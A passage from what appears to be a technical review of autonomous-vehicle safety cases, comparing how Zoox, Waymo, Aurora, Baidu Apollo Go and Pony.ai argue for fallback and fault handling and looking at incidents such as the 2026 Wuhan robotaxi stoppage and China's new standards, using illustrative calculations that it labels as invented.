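Zoox's 2026 framework, reprinted by CleanTechnica, divides risk into three domains. The first covers the driving software, including the separate collision checker. The second covers the vehicle and its hardware, and the third covers operations, including mistakes by remote staff and faults in their tools. Zoox estimates how often each domain will cause a collision, an injury or a death, then combines the estimates into a figure it calls CIF (collision, injury and fatality), expressed as miles per event at each level of severity.

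Zoox updates the figure and checks it against targets before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations. The targets come from US crash records and mileage data, adjusted for the speeds of the roads its cars use. Zoox aims for its cars to be "significantly safer" than human drivers.

Miles per event can't simply be added, so the calculation uses rates:

1/M = 1/M_d + 1/M_p + 1/M_o

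- M is the expected number of miles per event for the whole service.
- M_d is the number of miles per event caused by driving decisions.
- M_p is the number of miles per event caused by failures of the vehicle platform.
- M_o is the number of miles per event caused by operations.

The figures below are invented and cover injuries only.

| Source of risk | Miles per injury | Injuries in 20 million miles |
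|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2 million | 10 |
| Vehicle platform | 20 million | 1 |
| Operations | 10 million | 2 |
| Total | 1.54 million | 13 |

If the target were one injury per 1.5 million miles, this release would barely meet it. Perfect hardware would improve the total only to one injury per 1.67 million miles, while halving the injuries from driving would improve it to one per 2.5 million.

The small platform figure in the table is based on the fallback layers working. Suppose a dangerous hardware fault occurs every 100,000 miles, or 200 times in 20 million miles, and that one of those 200 faults injures someone when the backups work, but one in five would without them. Without backups, the platform would then cause 40 injuries instead of one, and the total injury rate would worsen to one per 385,000 miles. Zoox would have to publish the fault rate and the estimated success rate of the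 backups along with the total injury rate to show how much the result depends on fallback.

Zoox uses different evidence for each domain. For driving, it searches simulated scenarios for the conditions most likely to cause a crash, then weights the results by how often its fleet encounters those conditions. It also replays recorded drives and stages some scenes on closed courses. Human-supervised test vehicles then run the candidate software on public roads. For the platform, Zoox combines failure analysis with the fault injection tests described earlier. For remote assistance, it trains and tests staff on scenarios drawn from its own hazard analysis.

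Zoox acknowledges that one figure isn't enough, because a rare situation may hardly affect the total even if the car handles it badly. Zoox therefore keeps a separate set of rare collision scenarios, in which the car must do at least as well in simulation as what Zoox calls nominal human drivers. It also requires its hardware to meet ISO 26262, and tracks near misses and traffic violations separately.

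### What three million miles can confirm

The Next Web points out that Zoox never defines "significantly safer" and doesn't give the figure its fleet currently achieves. Without these two numbers, nobody outside the company can tell by what margin a release passed. The Next Web also notes that Zoox relies on analysis because it has driven far fewer miles than Waymo.

Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president in charge of system design and mission assurance, gave Axios a different reason. The robotaxi has no human controls, so Zoox could not drive it for millions of supervised miles before going driverless. Zoox began with a small fleet and compared the fleet's results with the predictions. Hommes said that 3 million miles of driving now give "quite a high confidence" in those predictions.

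That is plausible for minor collisions, which happen often enough to count, but much less convincing for injuries. At the invented rate of one per 1.54 million miles, Zoox should expect about two injuries in 3 million miles. If the true rate were twice as high, Zoox would still have about a one in four chance of seeing two or fewer. The mileage confirms very little about deaths. Even 3 million miles without a death would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate was below about one per million miles, which would be a terrible record for a human driver.

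### Adding up risk or weighing it

The two companies disagree about whether such a total is possible. In their 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues state that a fully quantitative sum of risks from such different sources "is not currently achievable". Hommes told Axios that Zoox adds up all the risk, and believes no other company does. Hommes is familiar with Waymo's work, since Waymo's 2020 paper lists Hommes among its contributors.

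| | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| How the evidence comes together | Executives weigh twelve criteria | One estimate must meet its targets, alongside separate tests |
| Human comparison | Crash rates and an attentive model driver | Crash rates and nominal drivers in rare scenarios |
| Main place of fallback | System safety, verification and impeded progress | Platform risk |
| Approval targets in these documents | Not given | Not given |
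| Road experience cited | More than 220 million miles | About 3 million miles |

Zoox can add the rates even if the causes are related, as long as it counts each crash once. It would need a rule for crashes with more than one cause, such as when a weak sensor leads the software to misjudge a pedestrian.

The individual estimates are the harder part. Hardware makers have failure data for many parts, but nobody has comparable data on how often new fallback software contains a serious bug, or how often a remote worker will approve a bad route. Some of these numbers must rest on judgement, which supports Waymo's position. But to calculate a sum, engineers have to state how large they think each risk is, which Waymo's method doesn't require. Zoox's estimate is probably more useful for comparing two releases under the same assumptions than for predicting how many people its cars will injure.

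Because Waymo relies on judgement, a committee can explain away an awkward result. To counter this, staff who did not develop the test methods write the safety case. They have to state each argument's limitations and the alternatives they rejected, and a separate internal reviewer looks for bias. These precautions are sensible, but all the reviewers that Favarò and colleagues describe work for Waymo.

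### Which claims need the fallback layers

For detected faults, both safety cases rest almost entirely on fallback. The evidence comes from hazard analysis, failure rates and fault tests, because millions of miles driven with a working computer don't show what the car will do when that computer crashes. Zoox turns this evidence into part of its total, while Waymo turns it into requirements the car must meet.

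Claims about leaving the ODD depend on both fallback and a capable driver. Waymo's ADS won't accept a trip outside its service area, which is a simple check. Bad weather is harder to check for, because the software has to recognise it before the car can stop. Waymo tracks how often trips end early and why, on the road and in simulation, but such records can miss cases in which the car should have stopped but drove on. In July 2026, Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because, according to NHTSA (2026), their software might not detect heavy smoke.

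Both safety cases use testing and road data to address undetected misjudgements. Waymo relies mainly on its six behavioural criteria, and Zoox on its estimate for driving. Zoox's collision checker and any similar system at Waymo may prevent some crashes caused by these misjudgements, but neither company credits them with a separate reduction in risk. The argument about undetected misjudgements is probably the most important part of both safety cases, since neither the Tempe crash nor the Cruise crash involved a broken component.

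Neither company offers a guarantee about a learned module. Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2023 that showing a criterion is met "can be a matter of expert judgment", and in 2025 that the twelve criteria are not sufficient by themselves. Zoox's figure is an estimate for one version of the software in one set of conditions. The claims closest to a guarantee are about conventional parts, for example, that a second brake controller will take over within a set time after the first loses power. Engineers can state that requirement exactly and test it repeatedly, but meeting it does not show whether the car will recognise a pedestrian.

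## Aurora's safety case and fault management for driverless trucks

Aurora, which hauls freight with driverless trucks in Texas, sets out its safety argument as a tree of claims, of which it has published only the top four levels. The top claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five principles support it, and each divides into narrower claims. *Aurora自动驾驶安全案例框架* (2021), a reprint of the published levels in the Chinese electronics magazine 电子技术应用, contains 271 claims across the five branches.

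| Principle | What Aurora has to show | Public claims |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | 184 |
| Fail-safe | It stays acceptably safe when something fails | 15 |
| Continuously improving | Aurora finds and resolves potential safety problems | 26 |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 27 |
| Trustworthy | The company's culture, openness and outside reviews deserve trust | 19 |

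Aurora's safety case framework is a general tree of claims, and the company selects the ones that apply to each use. According to Aurora (2022), the safety case for driving with a human operator on board had about 200 claims, and the one for driving without an operator had almost 500. According to *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023), removing the operator eliminates claims about hiring and training operators and adds claims about reaching a minimal risk condition after a fault.

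### One branch from claim to evidence

One line of argument under the fail-safe principle runs as follows:

1. The vehicle is acceptably safe on public roads.
2. It is acceptably safe when faults and failures occur.
3. Its methods of dealing with faults are effective enough.
4. The response it selects reduces the risk to an acceptable level.
5. "Minimum risk maneuvers are reliably executed when triggered."

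Three other claims accompany the fifth: the truck must begin its response in time, the maneuver must carry reasonably little risk, and the truck must be able to perform it with the fault still present. Elsewhere in the branch, Aurora has to show that its monitors detect enough faults and that unplanned minimal-risk maneuvers are rare enough.

Aurora assigns each claim to a team, which collects the evidence for it. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) distinguishes product evidence, such as test plans and results, from process evidence, such as an internal audit showing that staff followed the procedure. For the fifth claim, the product evidence could be a record of trucks pulling over after engineers disabled a sensor, and the process evidence could be an audit of how staff ran those tests.

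A Safety Review Board of senior leaders then decides whether operations can go ahead. If a requirement fails its test, the board may have the problem fixed or reduced, or accept the remaining risk, so a finished safety case can include requirements that the truck did not meet.

The public claims use phrases such as "reasonably low" and "acceptably high" without numbers. Beuse and Lieu defend the loose wording, saying it lets Aurora replace an outdated standard or method without rewriting the argument. That is a fair reason for leaving numbers out of the claims, but without them outsiders can't tell whether "reliably" means 99 percent of attempts or 99.999 percent.

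### The Fault Management System, step by step

Aurora's Fault Management System is the part of the truck's software that has to make the fail-safe claims true. Aurora's 2025 safety report and Muzaffar (2023), in *Capability spotlight*, describe these steps:

1. **Detection.** Every component regularly reports the results of its health checks. Each check corresponds to a condition for normal driving, so a failed check counts as a fault.
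2. **Severity.** The system works out how much the fault affects the truck's ability to drive safely.
3. **Choice of response.** Engineers have assigned a response to each type of failure in advance, and the system considers the state of the whole truck before it acts. The truck may slow down, pull over or stop immediately. It also contacts a remote specialist.
4. **Pull-over.** The truck turns on its hazard lights, and its motion planner plots a path. If possible, it leaves the highway for a "preferred pullover", a stopping place that Aurora has chosen on a frontage road. Otherwise it uses the shoulder.
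5. **Stop.** The truck stays where it is while the specialist confirms that it has stopped safely and examines the fault.
6. **Return to traffic.** If the specialist can clear the fault remotely, the truck checks its own systems, signals and waits for a gap. If not, Aurora sends a roadside crew.

If the fault clears before the truck reaches a preferred pullover, the truck continues its trip. ISO would presumably not count this as a minimal-risk maneuver, since under its definition the ADS cannot return to normal driving by itself. Continuing is risky if the fault is intermittent. A loose connector might pass its check for a minute and fail again after the truck has driven past the exit, and Aurora doesn't say how long a fault must stay clear.

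The pull-over also relies on the partly learned motion planner. As backups, Aurora lists redundant steering, braking, power, communication and computing, and it mentions a "fault tolerant controller" separate from the main computer. Aurora does not say how far the truck could drive using that controller alone. It calls the risk of a part and its backup failing together for the same reason "very small" but gives no figure.

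Under Aurora's resilient principle, a truck that has come to a complete stop after a collision immobilises itself. This rule would have prevented the second movement in the Cruise crash, provided the car had detected the collision and stopped first.

Other truck developers describe similar schemes. Torc, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, also ranks faults by seriousness and matches its response to the rank. Waabi, a Canadian company, promises that its truck will reach a minimal risk condition after any single independent fault or any set of dependent faults (those that share a cause or trigger one another).

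Waabi's promise is easier to test than Aurora's wording because a single counterexample would disprove it. The promise doesn't cover two unrelated faults at the same time, such as a main brake controller failing when its backup has been broken for weeks. Like Aurora's fail-safe branch, it also doesn't cover a truck that misjudges the road while all its parts are working.

### Fault-injection tests on Texas highways

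Aurora tested the Fault Management System in simulation and on closed tracks, then began testing it on public highways in Texas in June 2022, with two human operators in each truck. Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022) describes one test, in which an operator cut off the data from the front centre lidar. The system detected the missing data, identified the sensor and treated its loss as a critical risk. The truck turned on its hazard lights, slowed down, found a wide enough shoulder and stopped there. An operator then drove it back onto the highway, because the software could not yet merge from the shoulder. Aurora added that ability in December 2022.

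Aurora reported that its trucks completed dozens of tests a day with artificial faults of varying severity, but it did not publish the success rate. At 36 tests a day, for example, 300 tests would take just over eight days. If all 300 succeeded, Aurora could be 95 percent confident that the truck responds correctly to faults of that kind at least 99 percent of the time.

A sensor that stops sending data is one of the easiest faults to detect. The fail-safe branch also needs evidence about harder faults, such as the calibration errors mentioned earlier, and tests on missing data can't provide it.

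### Why a loaded truck is harder to stop

A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes) and be 70 feet (21 metres) long. Aurora's trucks usually cruise at 65 mph (29 metres per second). The table compares a truck with a car at that speed, using illustrative braking rates. The delay before braking is half a second for the car and one second for the truck, because air brakes take time to build up pressure.

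| Vehicle and stop | Braking, in metres per second squared | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Car, hard braking on a dry road | 8 | 67 m |
| Loaded truck, hard braking on a dry road | 4 | 135 m |
| Loaded truck, hard braking on a wet road | 2.5 | 198 m |
| Loaded truck, gentle stop | 1.5 | 310 m |

On a dry road, the truck travels 29 metres during the delay. It then takes 29² ÷ (2 × 4), or about 105 metres, to brake to a stop, for a total of about 135 metres.

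These distances show why a truck needs a long-range sensor and why losing one is serious. Aurora's lidar detects objects more than 450 metres away, which Aurora says gives the truck nearly nine seconds more to react than conventional lidar. At 65 mph, nine seconds is about 260 metres, so a truck with only conventional lidar would detect an object at about 190 metres. It could stop in time on a dry road but not quite on a wet one. To stop gently within that distance, it would have to drive at about 50 mph, which creates some risk on a fast highway.

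The trailer also makes pulling over harder. If the truck brakes hard while steering on a slippery surface, the trailer can push the tractor sideways and fold against it. Pulling onto the shoulder combines braking and steering, so the truck has to do it gradually and needs a long stretch of clear shoulder. A 10-foot shoulder, which is common on US interstates, leaves only 18 inches between an 8.5-foot-wide trailer and the traffic lane, even if the truck stops at the outer edge. A bridge may have no usable shoulder.

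Federal rules require a truck driver who stops on a highway to put out warning triangles within ten minutes, which a truck with no one aboard can't do. Aurora's trucks flash amber lights instead, and in October 2025 the US trucking regulator gave the company a temporary waiver to use lights in place of triangles. The lights start at once, and nobody has to walk along the highway. But on a divided highway, the farthest triangle stands 200 feet behind the truck, so a driver approaching at 65 mph passes it about two seconds before reaching the truck. Just beyond a bend or the top of a hill, a driver may see a triangle before seeing the truck's lights.

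Recovery can also take much longer than in a city. If the nearest roadside crew is 150 miles away and travels at 60 mph, the truck waits two and a half hours. In the invented freeway figures used earlier, pulling over caused 300 expected serious injuries per million stops and each minute on the shoulder added five, so that wait brings the total to 1,050. If driving on to a frontage road raised the initial figure to 500 but each minute there added only 0.1, the total would be 515. With these numbers, the frontage road is better whenever the wait exceeds about 41 minutes. Aurora's preferred pullovers therefore make sense for faults that leave the truck fit to drive a few more miles.

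Getting back onto the highway is also difficult. A loaded truck accelerating at 0.5 metres per second squared needs about 400 metres and 40 seconds to reach 45 mph. Muzaffar notes that it needs enough clear shoulder ahead to do this, and that grass, narrow shoulders and nearby ramps make the merge harder. A truck may therefore recover from its fault but be unable to leave the shoulder safely until traffic thins out.

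### The Command Center

Aurora's Command Center is staffed whenever the company's trucks are on the road. The staff dispatch and monitor the trucks, and advise them in situations such as an unusual road closure. They can also speak to police officers who have stopped a truck. They cannot drive the trucks remotely, and a truck follows their advice only if its own software determines that doing so is safe.

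When a fault occurs, the specialist receives the truck's state, its sensor feeds and a description of the fault. The truck can stop without the specialist but needs clearance to leave afterward. This division is sensible because a delayed answer keeps the truck stopped longer but does not affect the emergency maneuver. It also gives a person the chance to notice something around the truck that its software has missed.

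During the San Francisco power cut, many vehicles needed help at once. Aurora could face the same problem if a dust storm or heavy rain across west Texas sent dozens of its trucks to the roadside within minutes. Remote staff could eventually clear the backlog, but trucks with mechanical faults would still need roadside crews, who have to cover hundreds of miles of highway.

### Driverless service since May 2025

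Aurora began commercial driverless service between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. About two weeks later, Paccar asked for observers to return to the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Paccar builds the Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks that Aurora was using. Urmson said at the time that Paccar made the request because its trucks contained prototype parts. He considered an observer unnecessary for safety and wrote that the truck would still do all the driving, including any pull-over.

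Urmson did not name the parts. Aurora had approved its own safety argument, but the truck maker still wanted a person in the cab. The dispute shows how much the fail-safe branch depends on the truck maker, which supplies the steering, brakes and other equipment that Aurora's software has to control after a fault.

By October 2025, Aurora's trucks had covered 100,000 driverless miles, and Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) announced a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso. The total passed 250,000 miles in January 2026, when Aurora was preparing seven more driverless routes, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports 440,000 miles by June. Most of those miles were probably driven with an observer on board, since Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) still described trucks without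 one as a future step.

That step came in July 2026, when Aurora launched its second-generation hardware on trucks made by International. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the new equipment costs less and that Aurora designed it to last a million miles. Aurora (2026) expected to have hundreds of driverless trucks on the road by the end of the year. That July, Paccar's chief executive said the company did not yet plan to remove drivers from its autonomous trucks.

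In October 2025, Aurora reported no collisions attributed to its driving system, which leaves out crashes it blames on someone else. Even 100,000 miles without any collision would show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below one per 33,000 miles, roughly what a long-haul driver covers in four months. Aurora also reported that every load had arrived on time, which suggests that long roadside waits were rare. A count of pull-overs caused by real faults, and of how many needed a roadside crew, would be better evidence for the fail-safe branch than the collision or delivery record.

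### How much rests on fault response

The fail-safe branch contains less than 6 percent of the public claims, while the proficient branch contains 68 percent. These percentages exaggerate the difference because 107 of the 184 proficiency claims concern engineering processes and writing requirements, and 22 concern human operators. Only 27 concern how well perception, prediction, planning and the truck's other systems perform, and seven concern testing and release.

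The number of claims is also a poor guide to their importance. A driverless truck has nobody to take over when a part breaks, so the overall claim does not hold if the 15 fail-safe claims do not, however well the truck normally drives.

Aurora's safety case addresses detected faults in its fail-safe branch. It addresses exits from the operational design domain (ODD) in its proficiency branch, with one claim that the truck detects them and another that it handles them safely.

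Aurora's safety case relies on its proficiency claims to cover misjudgements that the system doesn't detect. The public version has no claim about a separate system that catches the planner's mistakes, although Aurora builds fixed rules into the planner itself. One proficiency claim requires potentially harmful events to stay below a target rate, but the public version doesn't give that rate.

Aurora's published evidence of proficiency comes largely from simulation. Aurora recreated fatal truck crashes that occurred on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022, and found 29 in which its system could have been driving the truck that started the crash. The simulated system prevented all 29. This is useful evidence that the system avoids some well-known human errors, but crashes that people caused can't show which new crashes the software might cause. On a test track, Aurora addressed one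 rare situation more directly by recording people lying in the road in various positions. It had never observed this on public roads, and a perception network trained without examples would be poorly prepared for it.

The public tree leaves out more than 200 of the claims in the driverless safety case, along with the thresholds, the test results and the risks that the Safety Review Board has accepted. In 2024, Aurora had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its safety management system. The auditors praised the system but did not assess whether the trucks meet the claims in the safety case.

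Beuse and Lieu argue that every developer should share its safety case openly, but they oppose requiring one by law because companies might treat it as a formality. That risk is real, yet without a requirement Aurora chooses the thresholds, judges its own evidence and decides how much of either to publish.

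## Baidu Apollo Go, Pony.ai and the Chinese rules

Baidu runs its robotaxis under the name Apollo Go. By mid-2026 they had driven more than 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) without a human driver, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). That is far more than Zoox or Aurora and about two-thirds of Waymo's total. Baidu's approach to fallback is easiest to see in open-source software it released in 2018 and in a mass stoppage in Wuhan in March 2026.

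### Monitor and Guardian in Baidu's software

Baidu publishes a version of its driving software, called Apollo, for other developers to use. Version 3.0, released in 2018, included two safety modules, Monitor and Guardian. Monitor watches the hardware and the other software modules. If one of them fails, Guardian blocks the normal driving commands before they reach the car's controls, and stops the car.

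How hard Guardian brakes depends on the car's ultrasonic sensors, the short-range type used for parking. If they are working and detect no obstacle, Guardian stops the car slowly. If they don't respond, it brakes hard at once. Guardian therefore handles a crashed planning program and a failed lidar in much the same way, by stopping the car without trying to reach the kerb.

This design is simple enough to test thoroughly, but the sensors are a weak basis for the choice because they typically detect objects only a few metres away. A car braking gently from 36 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, needs 25 metres to stop. Guardian also doesn't check the planned path. Unlike the guardian in Mobileye's scheme, it acts only on a reported failure, so if the planner is running normally but steering towards a pedestrian, Guardian lets the commands through.

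Apollo 3.0 was a platform for developers, and Baidu's robotaxis have changed a great deal since. In May 2024, Baidu presented Apollo ADFM, a large learned driving model, and its sixth-generation robotaxi, which it advertised as having ten kinds of redundancy and six minimal-risk strategies. Six strategies suggest that the car can do more than stop in its lane, but the counts don't show when the car chooses each strategy, how often one fails, or whether a single cause could make several fail.

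In 2020, Baidu introduced a remote driving service that lets staff drive a car over a 5G connection when it can't resolve a situation itself. Waymo's and Aurora's remote staff only advise. A remote driver can get a car past an obstacle that its software won't pass, but needs clear video and a fast connection. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, a car moving at 20 km/h travels 1.7 metres before it responds to what the remote driver has seen. If the connection drops, the car has to stop safely by itself.

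Remote driving also depends on someone noticing the problem in time. In August 2025, an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. The passenger was unhurt. If the software mistook the pit for ordinary road, nothing would have triggered a request for remote help.

### A false alarm in a Pony.ai car

Pony.ai trains its driving model in PonyWorld, a simulated environment where the model learns largely by trial and error instead of by copying human drivers. Penalties for simulated collisions make the model less likely to choose a dangerous path, but they can't stop the car from following one on the road, so it still needs separate checks and monitors.

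A monitor can itself cause a crash. On 28 October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in Fremont, California, had just turned right when a diagnostic check wrongly found a mismatch in the car's location data. The ADS shut down while the car was moving, and the car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. Nobody was hurt. California suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing, and in March 2022 the company recalled the software in three vehicles.

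A false alarm in a fault monitor usually leads to an unnecessary stop. This one was worse because the response took away control of the car instead of starting a minimal-risk maneuver. A backup that kept following the last planned path while braking might have prevented the crash. At 25 km/h, for example, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 6 metres, so the backup would have needed to steer for less than two seconds.

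### The Wuhan stoppage

Wuhan's traffic police began receiving reports of stopped Apollo Go cars at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 (Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*). The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu puts the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, some on elevated roads. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) puts it at 80 to 100 and reports that drivers rear-ended several of the cars. The police reported no injuries and gave a system failure as their preliminary explanation.

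FintecDaily reprints one passenger's account of the fallback. The car moved jerkily as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed a driving-system fault, an instruction to stay belted in, and a notice that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and agreed that the passenger could leave, and the door opened normally.

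凤凰网科技 describes another passenger who spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before the police came, and who got no effective help from the SOS button or the phone on the rear screen. Spooky reports that some passengers couldn't open the doors and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

The cause remains uncertain. 凤凰网科技 states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal-risk strategy of stopping on the spot, but names no source. The agent's remark about the network fits that explanation. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily thought a safety self-check had probably stopped the cars. In September, the outlet reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

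The cars almost certainly shared a cause, whether in the network, the servers or the software. If each car in a fleet of 500 broke down independently once every 1,000 hours, the fleet would have one breakdown every two hours, not a hundred in an evening.

If the cause was a lost connection, the fallback met SAE International's definition, because the cars detected a problem and reached a stable stop. But stopping in a traffic lane was a poor choice. The cars would have lost remote help, but their sensors, computers and brakes presumably still worked, so they could have pulled over or left the elevated road at the next exit. In the invented freeway figures used earlier, waiting 90 minutes in a traffic lane led to 9,050 expected serious injuries per million stops, compared with 750 for pulling over and waiting just as long, even for a car with no working sensors on its right side.

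A lost connection would also have been a common-cause failure, because it would have both stopped the cars and kept remote staff from driving them away. A car that depends on remote staff to recover from a stop therefore shouldn't stop in traffic just because it has lost contact with them.

Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China then withheld authorisation for robotaxis for several months and restored it in July. Apollo Go returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August, according to FintecDaily. Some users there completed trips, while others could order a car but waited a long time without getting one.

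### China's first mandatory standard

On 30 July 2026, China approved GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Until then, China has a recommended standard from 2024, which also covers fallback, according to Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024).

The industry ministry's announcement, reprinted in 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), requires that the system be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver and not create unreasonable risk for its users or other people on the road. The standard also specifies when the car must start a minimal-risk maneuver, called a "minimal-risk strategy" in Chinese, and how the car must carry it out.

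Sun Hang, one of the drafters, explained the stopping rule to the state news agency Xinhua (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). A Level 3 car should aim to stop at the roadside, clear of traffic. A Level 4 car should aim to stop in a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic, and it can't rely on a driver on board. This is a more demanding goal than the UN's mitigated risk condition, which a car can meet by stopping in its lane.

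The cars that stopped on Wuhan's main roads would have missed the standard's goal of stopping somewhere safe. But it is only a goal, because a car that has lost its steering can't reach a safe area. Inspectors will have to decide which failures excuse stopping in the lane, which is much the same problem Smith raised about the SAE definition.

According to 凤凰网科技, the version of the standard submitted for approval in June required the car to choose a reasonable response by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The final text also covers remote assistance, as TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports. If the draft requirement survived, it addresses the most likely explanation of the Wuhan stoppage, though its effect depends on what inspectors accept as reasonable. A company could argue that stopping at once is reasonable,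 even though doing so left cars on elevated roads in Wuhan.

For approval, inspectors will assess the manufacturer's safety management and review a safety file for the vehicle, and an independent laboratory will then test the system on a track, on public roads and in simulation. IGARR's *China* (2026), a note on the standard written before its approval, uses the term "safety case" for the document that inspectors assess. Baidu and Pony.ai will therefore need a reviewed safety file for new Level 4 vehicles, whether they or a manufacturing partner prepare it. The ministry's announcement describes how inspectors will examine the file but does not mention a duty to publish it.

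Subsidiaries of Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, another Chinese robotaxi developer, also helped to draft a proposed Beijing standard for track tests, along with universities and a police research institute, according to the notes to the standard, 北京市市场监督管理局's *《智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分：乘用车》北京市地方标准编制说明*. The draft, 北京市市场监督管理局's *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分*, includes tests of minimal-risk strategies and of communication between the car and the cloud. Developers' help is useful because they know where their systems are likely to fail, but they also have an interest in tests that their cars can pass.

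Engineers can see how one car responds when they cut its connection on a test track, but not whether a hundred disconnected cars would find enough places to stop or how long their passengers would wait for help.

### City rules on stopping and remote staff

Cities set most of the detailed conditions for running cars without a person on board. The table is based on *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an English-language guide whose author compiled it with language models and advises readers to consult the official texts.

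| Place | In force since | Response to failure | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 30 October 2026 | An immediate minimal-risk strategy; the company must send people to an immobilised car within 15 minutes | One for each car, or one for three with approval |
| Jiangmen | 25 September 2026 | Redundant systems that can reach a minimal risk condition, including after a lost connection | At least one for three cars |
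| Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen | May 2026 | A way for staff to intervene remotely or arrange human control | Remote monitoring of each car's status |
| Chongqing | 1 November 2026 | Intervention by a safety officer when needed | Takeover through a cloud platform allowed |

The Shanghai figures apply to road tests and demonstration services without a safety officer on board. Commercial services need further approvals, including transport permits and a place in the national vehicle catalogue.

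Shanghai's rules set three triggers for fallback: a failure, operation outside the design conditions, and an inability to continue driving. The third is broader than either of SAE International's triggers and could cover a working car that can't find a way past a blocked road. But the car still has to detect that it is stuck, so the rule does little about undetected misjudgements.

The 15-minute rule limits how long a car waits before help sets out, though help may take longer to arrive. The rule could also change which kind of stop is best. Under the hypothetical figures used earlier, if help arrives quickly, stopping in lane is the better choice for a car without working right-hand sensors on a city street, but not on a freeway.

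The staffing rule matters most when many cars need help at once. Suppose every car asks at the same moment and each request takes two minutes. Under Shanghai's ratio of one person for three cars, the last car waits four minutes for its turn. With one person for 40 cars, as in the earlier example of an overloaded remote team, it waits 78 minutes. Shanghai's ratio therefore provides a good deal of protection, at a high cost in wages. It doesn't help if the connection fails, so Jiangmen's requirement for a fallback that works without communications is more useful in that case.

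Shanghai also requires companies to send data continuously to a city platform and to suspend their activities if the transmission fails. Suspending activities is sensible if it means accepting no new trips and bringing the cars in, but a company that complied by stopping every car on the spot could repeat the Wuhan stoppage.

Several places require a minimum test distance before a company can remove the driver. Pingshan generally requires at least 15,000 kilometres of local road testing with the same type of vehicle before driverless tests begin. Covering that distance without a dangerous error would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that such errors happen less than once in 5,000 kilometres. Jiangmen requires a total of 300,000 kilometres of testing and demonstration driving before a paid service, and covering that distance without a dangerous error would lower the limit to one in 100,000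 kilometres. These thresholds can screen out very poor systems but provide little evidence about rare failures, such as a backup computer that doesn't take over.

### Comparing the evidence with that from American companies

In November 2026, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times better than human drivers', according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). The ratio alone doesn't show which crashes Baidu counted or whether the human drivers used similar roads.

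Baidu's 240 million kilometres are enough for a careful comparison of injury crashes. If human drivers on the same roads had one injury crash per million kilometres, they would have 240 over that distance, while a fleet ten times as safe would have about 24, a difference that chance could not explain. Fatal crashes are harder to compare because they are rarer. If human drivers had one per 100 million kilometres, they would still have about a one in eleven chance of covering Baidu's distance without any. A record with no deaths would therefore be encouraging but would not establish a tenfold improvement.

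Even a well-supported ratio would not be a safety case, and it would not count a car that blocks a road for two hours without hurting anyone. Baidu helped write a more structured document, *Safety First for Automated Driving*, which eleven companies published in 2019. It describes how Level 3 and Level 4 cars in general should handle faults and reach a minimal risk condition, but it includes no argument that Apollo Go's cars do so.

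Part of the contrast with American companies comes from disclosure rules. After the San Francisco power cut, outsiders could compare Waymo's filing with the city's evidence. The Cruise and Fremont crashes both led to public recall records. Public information about the Wuhan incident comes mainly from a short police notice, passengers' stories and press reports.

Chinese authorities may know much more about fallback than has been made public. Shanghai requires a company to suspend the activity concerned and report within 24 hours after a crash that injures someone or an event with major social impact, and to submit an analysis within five days. A national standard in force since January 2026 requires automated vehicles to record driving data, and in September the Supreme People's Court confirmed that courts can order companies to produce such data after a crash. The engineering may be good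 and officials may have examined it, but with so little public evidence, passengers and independent researchers have to rely on the judgement of companies and officials.

In April 2026, Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of its investigation, according to FintecDaily. A full report would show whether a lost connection stopped the cars, why they stayed in the traffic lanes, and whether Baidu has since tested the same failure across a whole fleet.

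## Recalls for errors that the fallback layers did not stop

Recalls in the United States make public some of the information that is missing about Wuhan. When a manufacturer finds a safety defect in its vehicles, federal law requires it to notify NHTSA and fix the defect free of charge. A robotaxi company owns its fleet and can usually send new software to every car, so a recall seldom requires a workshop visit. Waymo had updated all the affected cars before it filed each of its first four recalls.

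### What a recall filing discloses

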